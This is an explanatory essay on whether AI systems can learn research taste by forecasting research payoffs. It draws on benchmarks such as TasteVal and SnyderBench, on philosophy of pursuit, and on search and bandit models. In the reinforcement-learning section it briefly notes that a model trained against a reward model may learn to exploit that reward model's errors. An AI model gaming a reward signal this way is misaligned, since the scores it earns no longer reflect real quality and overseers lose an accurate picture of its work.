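# Can Research Taste Be Learned as Prediction from Feedback?

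## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Research taste is the judgment about which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows their results. *Research Taste* (2025), a short entry on the discussion forum LessWrong by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, describes it as an intuition that steers researchers toward productive inquiry. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally), uses the term more broadly. He includes both the choice of a problem and the smaller decisions made during a project, such as whether an odd result is worth investigating further or whether an experiment will settle the question.

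Whether a machine can have this judgment now matters in practice, because machines do much of the other work of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models match or outperform skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments. It lists research taste among the advantages people keep "for now". Other developers are working directly on the choice of what to research. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (Khosrowi, 2026) describes a family of systems that forecast discoveries and suggest questions and experiments to researchers, and so help set science's agenda.

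### The five premises

The case that AI can learn research taste appears in pieces, across essays, interviews and technical papers. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Choosing research is forecasting its payoff, the value a piece of research turns out to have by a stated standard.
2. Machines have learned forecasts of this kind elsewhere, for instance of which player will win from a given position in Go.
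3. Enough records of ideas and their results exist, or researchers can make enough, for a machine to learn from.
4. Those records are representative enough of the ideas a researcher might choose among.
5. What a machine learns from past research still holds at the frontier, where the ideas are new.

Therefore AI can acquire research taste by training.

Unlike the other premises, the precedents in games and elsewhere make the conclusion plausible without being strictly necessary to it. A machine might learn taste even if none had ever mastered Go, and might fail to learn it even though several have. Go has fixed rules and a winner at the end of every game, so how far the precedent applies to research depends on how closely research records can be made to resemble records of games. The quantity of records and their representativeness need separate treatment, because a million published experiments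 may be enough in number but help little with the kinds of idea that nobody publishes.

The conclusion also doesn't specify what level of skill counts as "research taste". It could mean ranking two similar experiments better than chance, or identifying the problem that will start a new field. Good evidence that the first can be learned may be no evidence that the second can.

### How a machine learns to forecast

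Suppose a battery laboratory has money for one project this year. It can test a new electrolyte additive or a new electrode coating. The director measures payoff by how many times the finished cell can charge and discharge before it loses a fifth of its capacity.

Supervised learning is learning from examples that come with answers. The laboratory gathers descriptions of its past projects together with the cycle counts they reached. Each count is an outcome label, the recorded result attached to an idea. A model reads a description and produces a score, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels better. When the examples come in pairs, a common method turns the two scores into a probability:

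P(additive beats coating) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of additive − score of coating))

If the additive scores 1.2 and the coating 0.4, the formula gives the additive a 69% chance of winning. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual winner, which is about 0.37 if the additive won and 1.17 if the coating did. Training therefore adjusts the model more after a confident mistake than after a mild success. After thousands of pairs, the model gives higher scores to descriptions that resemble past winners, though the resemblance may have nothing to do with why they won.

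Instead of using results as labels, the laboratory could train the model on which projects its director chose. This is imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the choices or judgments of experts. Such a model picks up the director's blind spots along with the director's skill. The labels could also come from a proxy, a measurable stand-in for payoff. The first systems trained under the name of scientific taste used citation counts as the proxy.

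*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) uses experimental results as feedback. Each example consists of a research goal and two competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods of jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). The label marks the idea that won on more of the benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare them. Wen, Si and colleagues' hypothesis is close to the whole argument of this section. They write that people develop research intuition through experience, and that language models could acquire it more efficiently by reading countless papers, analyzing the results and perhaps finding patterns too subtle for people to notice.

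Researchers usually grade this kind of predictor by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model picks the item that did better. If the battery laboratory has 100 old pairs that were not used to train the model, and the model picks the better item in 64 of them, its pairwise accuracy is 64%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models often change their answer when the same two ideas appear in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues therefore ask every question twice, once in each order, and count the answer as correct only if the model picks the winner both times. Under this rule, a model that always picks the idea listed first scores zero. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%, and one that guesses at random but keeps the same answer in both orders scores 50%. A score of 50% can thus reflect different abilities under different rules. Pairwise accuracy also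 treats a coating that lasts ten cycles longer the same as one that lasts ten thousand cycles longer, though the director would care a great deal about the difference.

A laboratory with a forecast still has to choose what to do. A policy is a rule or model that chooses the next action, such as funding the coating, dropping the additive or repeating last week's measurement. A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation. If the coating has cracked on two cells out of ten three months into the project, the value function estimates the cycle count the laboratory can expect if it carries on. AlphaZero, the game-playing program from Google DeepMind, contains both. One part of its network proposes moves, another scores positions, and a fixed search procedure uses the two together to look ahead. This account of AlphaZero comes from *Reinforcement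 learning, agency, and taste*, an essay by a mathematician on Anthropic's fellowship program and the model Claude Opus 4.7.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding outputs that lead to good results. Here the laboratory would let the model choose a project, carry out that project, and then adjust the model to make successful choices more likely. Nobody has to know the right answer beforehand, but the laboratory sees the result only of the project it funded. If it funds the coating and the coating reaches 900 cycles, it still doesn't know how the additive would have done. The model also gets only one reward a year if the laboratory runs one project a year.

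The laboratory could avoid the wait by using its old projects to train a reward model, which scores the outputs of another model during that model's training. The second model would write thousands of proposals and be rewarded for those with the highest scores, without any new battery experiments. Wen and colleagues suggest using their own predictor this way. But the second model may learn to exploit the reward model's errors. A reward model that is accurate on proposals from people could be much less accurate on proposals from a model trained to get high scores.

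### Who has made the argument

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has given perhaps the most direct version of this argument. He proposes training AIs to predict the results of experiments and using their predictions to choose which experiments to run. He points out that it is very hard to train a person on the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small, while for an AI these results are relatively clean feedback. He would choose experiments by their value of information, meaning how much a result is expected to improve later decisions, which rules out experiments whose results the model can already predict with near certainty.

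This differs slightly from picking the project most likely to succeed. If the battery laboratory's model predicts with near certainty that the coating will reach 900 cycles, the laboratory would learn almost nothing from running the test, even if the test succeeded. Greenblatt's scheme combines a forecast of the results with a calculation of what they would change. He concedes that training very good taste might be somewhat tricky, and he has no strong view on how much it would speed up AI research.

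In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt describes a second route, through reinforcement learning. AI companies can give a model small research tasks with checkable results, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips to reach a target level of performance faster. They can plant a subtle bug in a training recipe and reward the model for finding it. They can also pick out the real experiments a model ran that plainly succeeded, and reinforce the behavior that led to them. Greenblatt expects the transfer from these exercises to real AI research to be "pretty good, but not amazing".

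Greenblatt thinks this kind of learning might fall short for large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries at them. There are far fewer chances to learn what to put into a major training run, or which tests to run beforehand to reduce the risk, than to learn how to tune a small model. Companies can get more practice by working at smaller scale, but the final model will be somewhat worse. In the interview, Patel raises a related worry. A model can learn quickly from rewards for improving a small training run, but the idea of studying scaling laws, the regularities that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, proves useful only after a much longer series of steps. Greenblatt replies that machine learning is a shallow field compared with mathematics or physics, and that its progress depends less on deep abstractions than on good intuition about experimental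 detail. He may be right, but if his argument depends on AI research being shallow, it does not extend to fields like mathematics and physics.

Nanda is giving advice to human researchers, and he does not draw the conclusion about AI. He compares a novice's intuition to a neural network at the start of training, which is badly initialized and needs a lot of good, varied data. Researchers do not get much data. An experiment may return a result within hours or days, but it can take months to find out whether a research idea was good, and years to find out whether a whole direction was. He recommends that students guess what their mentor will advise before asking, because a mentor's answers work like labeled examples, while doing one's own research is more like slow reinforcement learning. Published papers are another source of examples, but a biased one, because failures tend not to appear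 in them.

The comparison both supports and weakens the argument. If taste comes from feedback, a machine that can absorb more feedback than any person has an obvious advantage. But better memory and faster reading wouldn't remove all the scarcity of feedback Nanda describes, because a ten-year research program takes ten years to produce its results, even for a machine. Nanda also applies the comparison mainly to gut feeling. He treats explicit understanding of a field as a separate ingredient of taste, which people can learn more easily by reading and talking to experts.

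In *You Can't Skip Exploration* (2025), Oliver Sourbut treats research as exploration and taste as a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Children and young animals have an evolved instinct for play, which teaches them about their bodies and surroundings, but nobody is born knowing which experiments on a new material are worth running. Researchers learn that from experience in their field, and one who changes fields has to relearn much of it. Sourbut thinks that even a reasoner far faster than any human, with all the world's general knowledge, would still have to run experiments to make discoveries, though it might choose them better.

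Sourbut thinks AI systems could acquire some taste from laboratory notes and interviews with experts, and that copies of a system could pool far more experience than any human gains in a career. But he questions how much of a researcher's feel for experiments is ever written down, since people usually learn more from attempting research than from reading about it. He also argues that taste becomes less useful as the research frontier moves. On this account, the existing written record, which is the cheapest source of training data, gives a system a start, but further progress depends on access to laboratories and computing power.

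He also distinguishes between coming up with promising proposals and telling good proposals from bad ones, which the five premises don't clearly separate. Taste includes both, but a forecaster does only the second. In the battery laboratory, it could rank the additive against the coating without ever suggesting that the electrode itself was the wrong material.

Anthropic suggests that research taste "might be just another AI capability", one that systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. In the same document, it calls it unclear whether today's training methods could unlock the judgment needed to choose problems. Its main evidence comes from 129 moments in real work sessions when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step, and another Claude model, which could see how the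 session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's. The proposals of the best model in November 2025 were judged better 51% of the time, and those of a newer model in April 2026 were judged better 64% of the time. Anthropic picked the moments because the researcher's choice was weak, so the figures do not show that the models have better judgment than its staff. The improvement between models is more informative, but it concerns only next steps within an investigation and does not show whether forecasting practice contributed.

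*Reinforcement learning, agency, and taste* dissents most sharply. The essay accepts that taste is a judgment about whether long, uncertain projects will succeed, but denies that practice at prediction is enough to produce it. It argues that training improves the abilities a system uses while steering toward an outcome. A child who chooses, designs and completes a science project learns something about which questions are worth asking, while one who follows somebody else's design learns to carry out designs. The essay cites an experiment by Held and Hein in which paired kittens saw the same sights, one while walking around a chamber and the other while riding in a gondola. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination of sight and movement.

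A model that learns from other people's results would be like the kitten in the gondola. The analogy is suggestive, but coordination in kittens is very different from ranking research projects, and in Greenblatt's reinforcement learning tasks the model already acts and bears the consequences. The essay's other objection, that taste has no correct answer, is harder to meet by changing the training method. According to the essay, researchers have different philosophies that lead to different kinds of work, and those with the greatest taste show it by disagreeing with what everyone else considers settled. If so, the battery director was exercising taste in choosing the cycle count, and the model that learned to forecast it had no part in that choice.

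## Whether choosing research problems is forecasting their payoff

Forecasting results by a standard someone else chose may be only part of research taste. How large a part depends on what people mean by "taste", since they use the word for several kinds of judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

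### Three judgments called taste

In the battery laboratory, choosing a question means deciding to work on how long cells last rather than on their price or fire risk. Choosing an experiment comes next, when the director decides which additive to test, at what temperature, and when to give up on it. Interpreting results means deciding, for instance, whether forty extra cycles are a real improvement or just a difference between two batches of cells.

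Choosing experiments is the part of research taste most like forecasting, because the question and the measure are already fixed and the result arrives within months. Interpretation concerns results that are already in, so it isn't itself a forecast of payoff, but later forecasts depend on it. A director who mistakes batch differences for progress will expect too much of the next coating. Choosing a question requires forecasting what the laboratory could find out and also judging how much the finding would be worth.

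### What a forecast of payoff has to contain

A reasonable definition of expected payoff has four parts:

expected payoff = chance of success × value if successful × share that would not have happened anyway − cost

Suppose the laboratory can join a crowded direction, where twenty other groups are working on the same kind of electrode, or take up a neglected one. The crowded project has a 60% chance of success and would be worth 10 units, but the other groups would soon get most of the same results, so only a fifth of that value depends on the laboratory. The neglected project has a 20% chance of success and would be worth 20 units, nine-tenths of which nobody else would produce. Before costs:

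crowded: 0.6 × 10 × 0.2 = 1.2

neglected: 0.2 × 20 × 0.9 = 3.6

A model trained only to predict success would pick the crowded project, which is three times as likely to work. Multiplying chance by value still favors it, by 6 to 4. The neglected project is the better choice only when the calculation includes what others would have done, and only if it costs at most 2.4 units more. If its chance of success were 5% instead of 20%, its expected payoff would be 0.9, and the crowded project would be better. Learning to tell a 5% chance from a 20% chance takes many past cases.

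The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave a reason to take the third factor seriously. In 1902 he outlined a series of memoirs on logic for a grant application. In the outlines for *On the Justification of Abduction* and the memoirs that follow it, he reasoned that people can only hope to discover what time would reveal anyway. To discover something is therefore "simply to expedite an event that would occur sooner or later", and the art of discovery is "purely a question of economics". On this view, the third factor measures the laboratory's head start. If a result stays useful for ten years and rivals would have reached it two years later, the laboratory contributes two of the ten years, or 0.2.

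This factor is hard for a model to learn from research records. A record may show that a project succeeded and include some proxy for its value, but it rarely shows when somebody else would have done the same work. Near-simultaneous discoveries provide some evidence, but only when a rival was close enough to publish.

The formula also counts a failed project as worth nothing, which is often wrong. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) describe "no-lose theorems", arguments that researchers will learn a great deal from a project whatever its result. Physicists expected to learn much from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, whether its collisions confirmed the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A fuller formula would add the chance of failure times the value of what researchers learn from it. This term would bring the formula closer to the value of information,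 which matters most when one experiment guides the choice of the next.

### Deserving pursuit without deserving belief

Peirce had been working on the problem since at least 1879, when he published a short "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, reads it as an economic model of how to select research projects. In a passage available online as *§23. Economy of Research* (2004), Peirce observes that as knowledge of a subject becomes more complete and precise, its value rises more and more slowly, while the cost of adding to it rises faster and faster. Researchers should therefore start with the study that returns the most for its cost, continue until it returns no more than beginning another would, and then carry on both. The battery laboratory would work on the coating until another month on it was worth no more than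 a first month on the additive. A single ranking of projects isn't enough to make these choices, because the value of each project changes as the work goes on.

The hypothesis most likely to be true is not always the best one to work on. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished the context of acceptance, in which scientists ask whether the evidence entitles them to treat a theory as true, from the context of pursuit, in which they ask whether it deserves further work. Duerr and Fischer cite Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation, which everyone knows is a gross simplification but many researchers consider well worth exploring. A hypothesis with a one-in-ten chance of being true may likewise be worth testing if the test takes few resources and a positive result would change the field.

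Duerr and Fischer add that weaker kinds of reasoning are legitimate when the question is only what to pursue. An analogy with another field proves very little, but it can be a good reason to spend a month on an idea. Two unproven theories can also both be worth working on even if they contradict each other, which may make it impossible to accept both. Estimating how likely a claim is to be true is therefore a different skill from estimating whether it is worth investigating, and training a machine on the first may not produce the second.

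Philosophers have proposed various signs that an idea deserves pursuit. Laudan proposed the rate at which it has been solving problems. Researchers can measure this rate from the record, but a research program may be about to run out of problems it can solve. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on a University of Turku blog, makes this point and quotes the philosopher Thomas Nickles, who thinks the decision about what to work on depends less on an idea's track record than on its promise for future innovation. Promise is harder to measure. Duerr and Fischer would estimate it by asking which theoretical virtues, such as explanatory power, coherence and agreement with observation, an idea can reasonably be expected to have once researchers have developed it.

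Some of this work directly supports the forecasting premise. In a doctoral thesis that builds on Peirce, Nyrup argues that whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing depends on the consequences of pursuing it, and he develops this idea in a family of decision-theoretic models. Fischer, in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that experiments need the same kind of appraisal as theories. Penn and Bauer object to treating worth as a fixed quantity, and describe resource decisions as part of a changing trajectory of support. A forecaster can accommodate this by updating its estimates as results come in, just as a value function's estimate changes during a game.

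### Objections to the premise

A forecast can estimate how much of something a research project will produce, but it can't establish that the thing is worth having. Most truths about the world, such as the exact number of dust grains on a particular shelf, interest nobody. Science looks for significant truths, and Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that what counts as significant depends on people's practical needs and curiosity. Data about the dust alone therefore can't show whether the number of grains matters.

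People can set the standard and leave the forecasting to the machine in cases like the battery laboratory, where the director can announce that cycles are what count. This works less well when a result's value depends on several things. Duerr and Fischer doubt that weighing theoretical virtues can usually be turned into a numerical calculation, though they require that an evaluator's trade-offs between virtues agree with the evaluator's judgments about other cases, especially clear ones. A machine might infer such weights from enough past judgments, but it would then be learning what experts value, which is imitation learning, and only the rest of its task would be forecasting. So choosing research problems is forecasting their payoff once someone has set the standard, and in the more open-ended parts of science, setting the standard is a good deal of the work.

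In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman question whether anyone can set a useful standard in advance, arguing that the steps toward an ambitious discovery usually don't resemble it. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among random variations, Stanley once bred a picture of a car from one that looked something like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels. Anyone scoring pictures by how much they looked like a car would have discarded the face. Stanley and Lehman recommend looking for what is new and interesting instead of pursuing a distant goal.

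A forecaster can expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. An insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing which ones, and a model could in principle learn which kinds of investigation tend to produce surprises. In his outlines, Peirce expected each further increment of knowledge to be less useful, on the whole, than the one before, with sudden exceptions such as Lord Rayleigh's small addition to what chemists knew about the density of nitrogen. Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the air was slightly denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds, and the discrepancy led to the discovery of argon. Most careful measurements of gas density don't lead to such discoveries. If a few such cases account for most of the payoff, a model needs a very large record to learn from, and someone has to wait long enough to label the cases correctly. These requirements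 limit how accurate the forecasts can be, but researchers who follow their sense of what is interesting may still be forecasting.

Oliver Sourbut pointed out that recognizing a good idea is different from having one. But a forecaster can be combined with a system that writes proposals. If one proposal in 200 is excellent, a system that writes 1,000 will produce about five excellent ones, and an accurate forecaster can find them. This works only if the system can produce good ideas, even if rarely.

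Finally, researchers who agree about all the probabilities may still want different things. One chemist wants to know why electrodes crack and another wants a cell that lasts, and neither is mistaken. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, points out that philosophers disagree about whether choosing a theory involves believing it. A field may well do better if its members pursue different things. Researchers do differ in practice. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) estimated agreement among experienced AI safety researchers at 77% on pairs of proposals, even after discussion and after discarding weakly held judgments.

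A model could meet this objection by forecasting payoff separately under each researcher's standard, which would give the two chemists different rankings. A model trained on pooled judgments might instead learn an average that matches nobody's taste. It would help to ask researchers to estimate the chance of success and its value separately, because results can eventually settle whether the coating will work, but not whether a longer-lasting cell matters more than an explanation of the cracks.

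### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

TasteVal, a benchmark published in October 2026, avoids most of these difficulties by setting the question in advance. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, wrote eight AI research tasks, each with a numerical score, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments and reads reports of their results but never writes or runs experiment code. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, carries out every experiment. The work stops after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

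The same division of labor applied to the 24 human experts, who had recent experience at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task after a paid literature review of four to sixteen hours. They designed and interpreted their experiments without AI help. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste as computing time saved. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. They tested 20 models, with six runs per task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The comparison is fairly demanding because it compares a model's average across runs with the best human attempt. But there are only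 eight tasks and the multipliers vary enormously between them, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. Final scores relative to the expert's, regardless of computing time, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore more in how quickly models reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

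Jaffe and Sherburn also tested forecasting directly. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments from the main runs, along with earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict each experiment's score. They measured errors relative to how much scores had typically been changing within the run. Guessing that the next score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation in training and scoring alone would give at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures. Newer models are better at both predicting experiments and choosing them, which fits the premise. But they are also better at most other things, so this is weak evidence that one skill produces the other.

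Making a model think longer produced a more suggestive result. Jaffe and Sherburn kept Claude Opus 5.0 from sitting idle between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. In these runs the model commonly wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It used computing time about 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no improvement. The model also searched the literature much more widely, which could explain some of any gain.

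That points to a weakness in defining taste as compute saved. A Researcher that already knows a good recipe from a published paper will reach a high score quickly, even if it has little sense of what an unfamiliar experiment would show. Knowing the literature is a large part of being a good scientist, but it isn't what most people mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn reduced this problem, but didn't remove it, by keeping the tasks secret and checking that no solution to a similar problem would transfer easily.

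The proposals were conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs by how new their ideas were. It found none with a structural component that didn't already exist in the literature. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't clearly support the view that ranking ideas is different from producing them. A 40-hour task with a clear score may not require new components.

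The human experts were still better at interpreting results in one respect. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run). A compute multiplier is a single figure for everything the model does, so it doesn't show this weakness separately.

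Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the clear score matters by making harder versions of four tasks, in which the model knew that its work would be scored but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the human experts had not attempted the harder versions, so they might have done worse too. Even so, a researcher choosing a problem usually has much less guidance than these models had, and Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problems.

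### SnyderBench and the choice of questions

Andy Hall and Andy Myers (2026) tested the choice of questions in a field where success is harder to measure. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, they asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and compared the proposals with the work of James Snyder, a leading political economist and one of Hall's former advisors. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, and together they produced over 260 usable proposals. Graders then saw a model's proposal beside a condensed version of a highly cited Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models, and others were PhD candidates in American politics who didn't know Snyder's work well.

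The graders judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach them more about something important. On design, they preferred GPT-4's proposals to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, though the two groups may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder's designs. These models learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident or rule exposes only one of two similar groups to a policy. 杨 (2026) reported in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, on the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of its comparisons on design.

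The results for questions were very different. According to 杨, only Claude Fable 5.1 did significantly better than Snyder, and no OpenAI model won even half of its comparisons. GPT-6.2 Astra, which was strong on design, did worse on questions than some cheaper models. A model can evidently be better at choosing a study than at choosing a question, even when it does both in a single page of text.

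It's less clear that the models lack taste in questions. Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better, and they wonder whether the quality of a political science question is a meaningful target. Perhaps people value a question partly because another person thought of it. But if the grades were pure noise, the models should have won about half the time, and most of them won less often. Some of the graders, possibly the AI ones, probably shared a preference.

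Snyder's papers were also a hard standard to meet on this point, because papers become highly cited partly when other researchers take up their questions. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the graders were also forecasting how much each one would teach. A model whose questions lost to Snyder's may have had worse taste than Snyder, or only different taste from the graders.

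## How forecasts become choices in bandit and value-of-information models

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as payoff, a laboratory must still turn its forecasts into decisions. In the simplest case, it scores each idea on a list once and pursues the highest-scoring one.

### Picking the best of many ideas

Imagine that the battery laboratory has N ideas, and that their true values and the model's forecasts both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The forecasts have a correlation of r with the true values, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means perfect agreement. In standard deviations above the average idea, the pick is then worth

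expected value of the pick = r × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The highest of 100 forecasts lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but only a fraction r of that lead carries over to the idea's true value. The rest is error that happened to raise this forecast. With r = 0.3, the chosen idea's expected value is about 0.75 standard deviations above average, and with r = 0.5 it is about 1.25. To reach 1.25 with the weaker forecaster, the laboratory would need about 40,000 ideas, because the expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of ideas.

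A correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 60% on randomly chosen pairs of ideas, and 0.5 to about 67%. Raising accuracy by seven percentage points can therefore help as much as having 400 times as many ideas.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, applied similar reasoning to a puzzle in drug discovery. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and testing them became much cheaper. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

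In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug has a score on a screening test and a true outcome in patients. A company develops only the candidates that score above a threshold, and it can set a higher threshold if it tests more candidates. Scannell and Bosley calculated the share of chosen candidates that would succeed, rather than their average value. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between score and outcome by 0.1 increased this share more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even testing thousands of times as many candidates barely increased the share.

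They suggest that drug discovery has become less efficient because good tests lead to cures, leaving researchers to work on uncured diseases, for which the available tests predict poorly. This hypothesis is hard to check because measuring precisely how well test results correlate with patient outcomes would require giving large numbers of candidate drugs to patients.

Scannell and Bosley also found that several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome in patients required screening 14 candidates for each success, while three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 required screening 70. Adding a second test could even lower the share of successes if it correlated closely with the first test but poorly with the outcome. A laboratory that checks one language model's forecasts against those of another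 model trained on the same papers may have this problem.

The bell curve probably understates how unequal research ideas are in value. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions, which often gave similar results, but not always. Extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. For instance, if each extra standard deviation of quality multiplied an idea's value by 7.4, the best 1% of ideas would hold about 37% of the total value. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 ideas would then yield about 3.9 times the value of an average idea if the correlation between forecasts and quality were 0.3, and 8.2 times if it were 0.5.

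Better forecasts are worth a lot in a field where a few enormous successes pull up the average, but they are harder to recognize. With the weaker forecaster, about 60% of picks would still be worth less than that average. A laboratory that made one pick a year could take decades to find out whether its forecaster was any good.

Heavy-tailed errors in the forecaster's scores do more harm. If one idea in a thousand has a flaw that makes its score far too high, a list of 100 ideas will probably contain none of these, but a list of 40,000 will contain about 40, and one of them will almost certainly rank first. So past some point, adding ideas makes the pick worse. This limits the usefulness of having one system write thousands of proposals for another to rank.

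### Why the average is not enough

A laboratory can usually try another project if its first one fails, so it also has to decide what order to try them in. Suppose the coating has a 50% chance of paying 10, the additive has a 10% chance of paying 30, and either pays nothing if it fails. Each costs 1 to test. Only one can go into the finished cell, so the laboratory keeps only the better result. The coating has the higher average payoff, 5 compared with 3.

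The economist Martin Weitzman solved the general problem. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gave each project an index, which in the simplest case, without delays, is the number z that solves

cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here X is the project's uncertain payoff and E denotes the expected value. The index z is the value of the laboratory's best existing result at which the test stops being worth its cost. For the coating, 0.5 × (10 − z) = 1, so z is 8. For the additive, 0.1 × (30 − z) = 1, so z is 20. The laboratory should next test the untested project with the highest index, and stop when its best result so far exceeds the index of every untested project.

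The additive therefore goes first, despite its lower average:

additive first: −1 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × (−1 + 0.5 × 10) = 5.6

coating first: −1 + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 10) + 0.5 × (−1 + 0.1 × 30) = 5.5

If the laboratory tests the coating first, it will still want to test the additive whatever the result, because a payoff of 30 would beat even a successful coating. Testing the additive first lets it skip the coating one time in ten, which saves 0.1 on average.

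In Weitzman's own, more extreme example, a company is considering two technologies for making the same product. One is cheaper to develop, takes half as long, and has a higher average saving, a better worst case and less variation. The other has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing, but the company should still develop it first.

The index doesn't depend on how bad the bad outcomes are, because the laboratory can fall back on its other projects. It rises when the good outcomes become more spread out, even if the average stays the same. Weitzman concluded that projects with a small chance of a high payoff should be "prime candidates for early investigation".

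This is a problem for forecasters that learn from pairs. The coating does better than the additive 45% of the time and worse 10% of the time, and both fail the rest of the time. A model trained to predict the winner would pick the coating and be right in 82% of the pairs that had a winner, but it would rank the two tests in the wrong order. To rank them correctly, it would need labels that record how large each success was, so that it could learn the chance of a very high payoff. Expected improvement, a common rule that scores a test by how much it should raise the best result so far, also puts the coating first here.

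Weitzman's rule assumes that the laboratory can run more tests after the first. If it has money for only one, it should test the coating, which is worth 4 after costs, compared with 2 for the additive. A poorer laboratory may therefore be right to choose the safer project even when a richer one with the same forecasts should choose the riskier one.

### Learning by trying

In Weitzman's model, one test reveals everything about a project. Most experiments are less conclusive, and researchers have to decide how long to keep testing something that may be worse than what they already have. Mathematicians study this as the bandit problem, in which someone chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees only the result of the option chosen. The name comes from slot machines, once known as one-armed bandits.

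Suppose the battery laboratory has an established process that produces a good batch of cells 80% of the time. A new process will either always work or never work, with even odds. The laboratory would rather have good cells sooner, so each good batch is worth 90% as much as one produced a batch earlier. Using the established process forever is worth 8 good batches today. If the laboratory tries the new process and it works, using it from then on brings the total to 10. If it fails, the laboratory loses one batch and returns to the established process, for a total of 7.2, which is 90% of 8. The average of 10 and 7.2 is 8.6, so the laboratory should try the new process, even though the next batch is less likely to be good.

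The value of information explains the difference. It is the expected payoff of deciding with the trial's result, minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Here the trial raises the expected payoff of all later batches from 7.2 to 8.1, so the information is worth 0.9. The trial batch itself has a 50% chance of being good instead of 80%, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.3, so the net gain is 0.6.

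The value of information depends on how often the laboratory can use what it learns. If it planned to make only two batches, it should stay with the established process. The information would also be worth nothing if the established process never failed, because no result could change the choice. Ryan Greenblatt proposes using this measure to choose AI experiments. A result's value then depends on how much it improves later choices, not on how surprising it is.

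These calculations become very large when there are many options and each test reveals only a little. In the 1970s, the statistician John Gittins found a way to calculate a number for each option separately. As Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, explain it, the method compares each uncertain option with a certain one. In the battery example, the Gittins index is the guaranteed payment per batch that would make the laboratory indifferent between accepting the payment forever and trying the new process, with the freedom to take the payment later. It solves

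z = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × z

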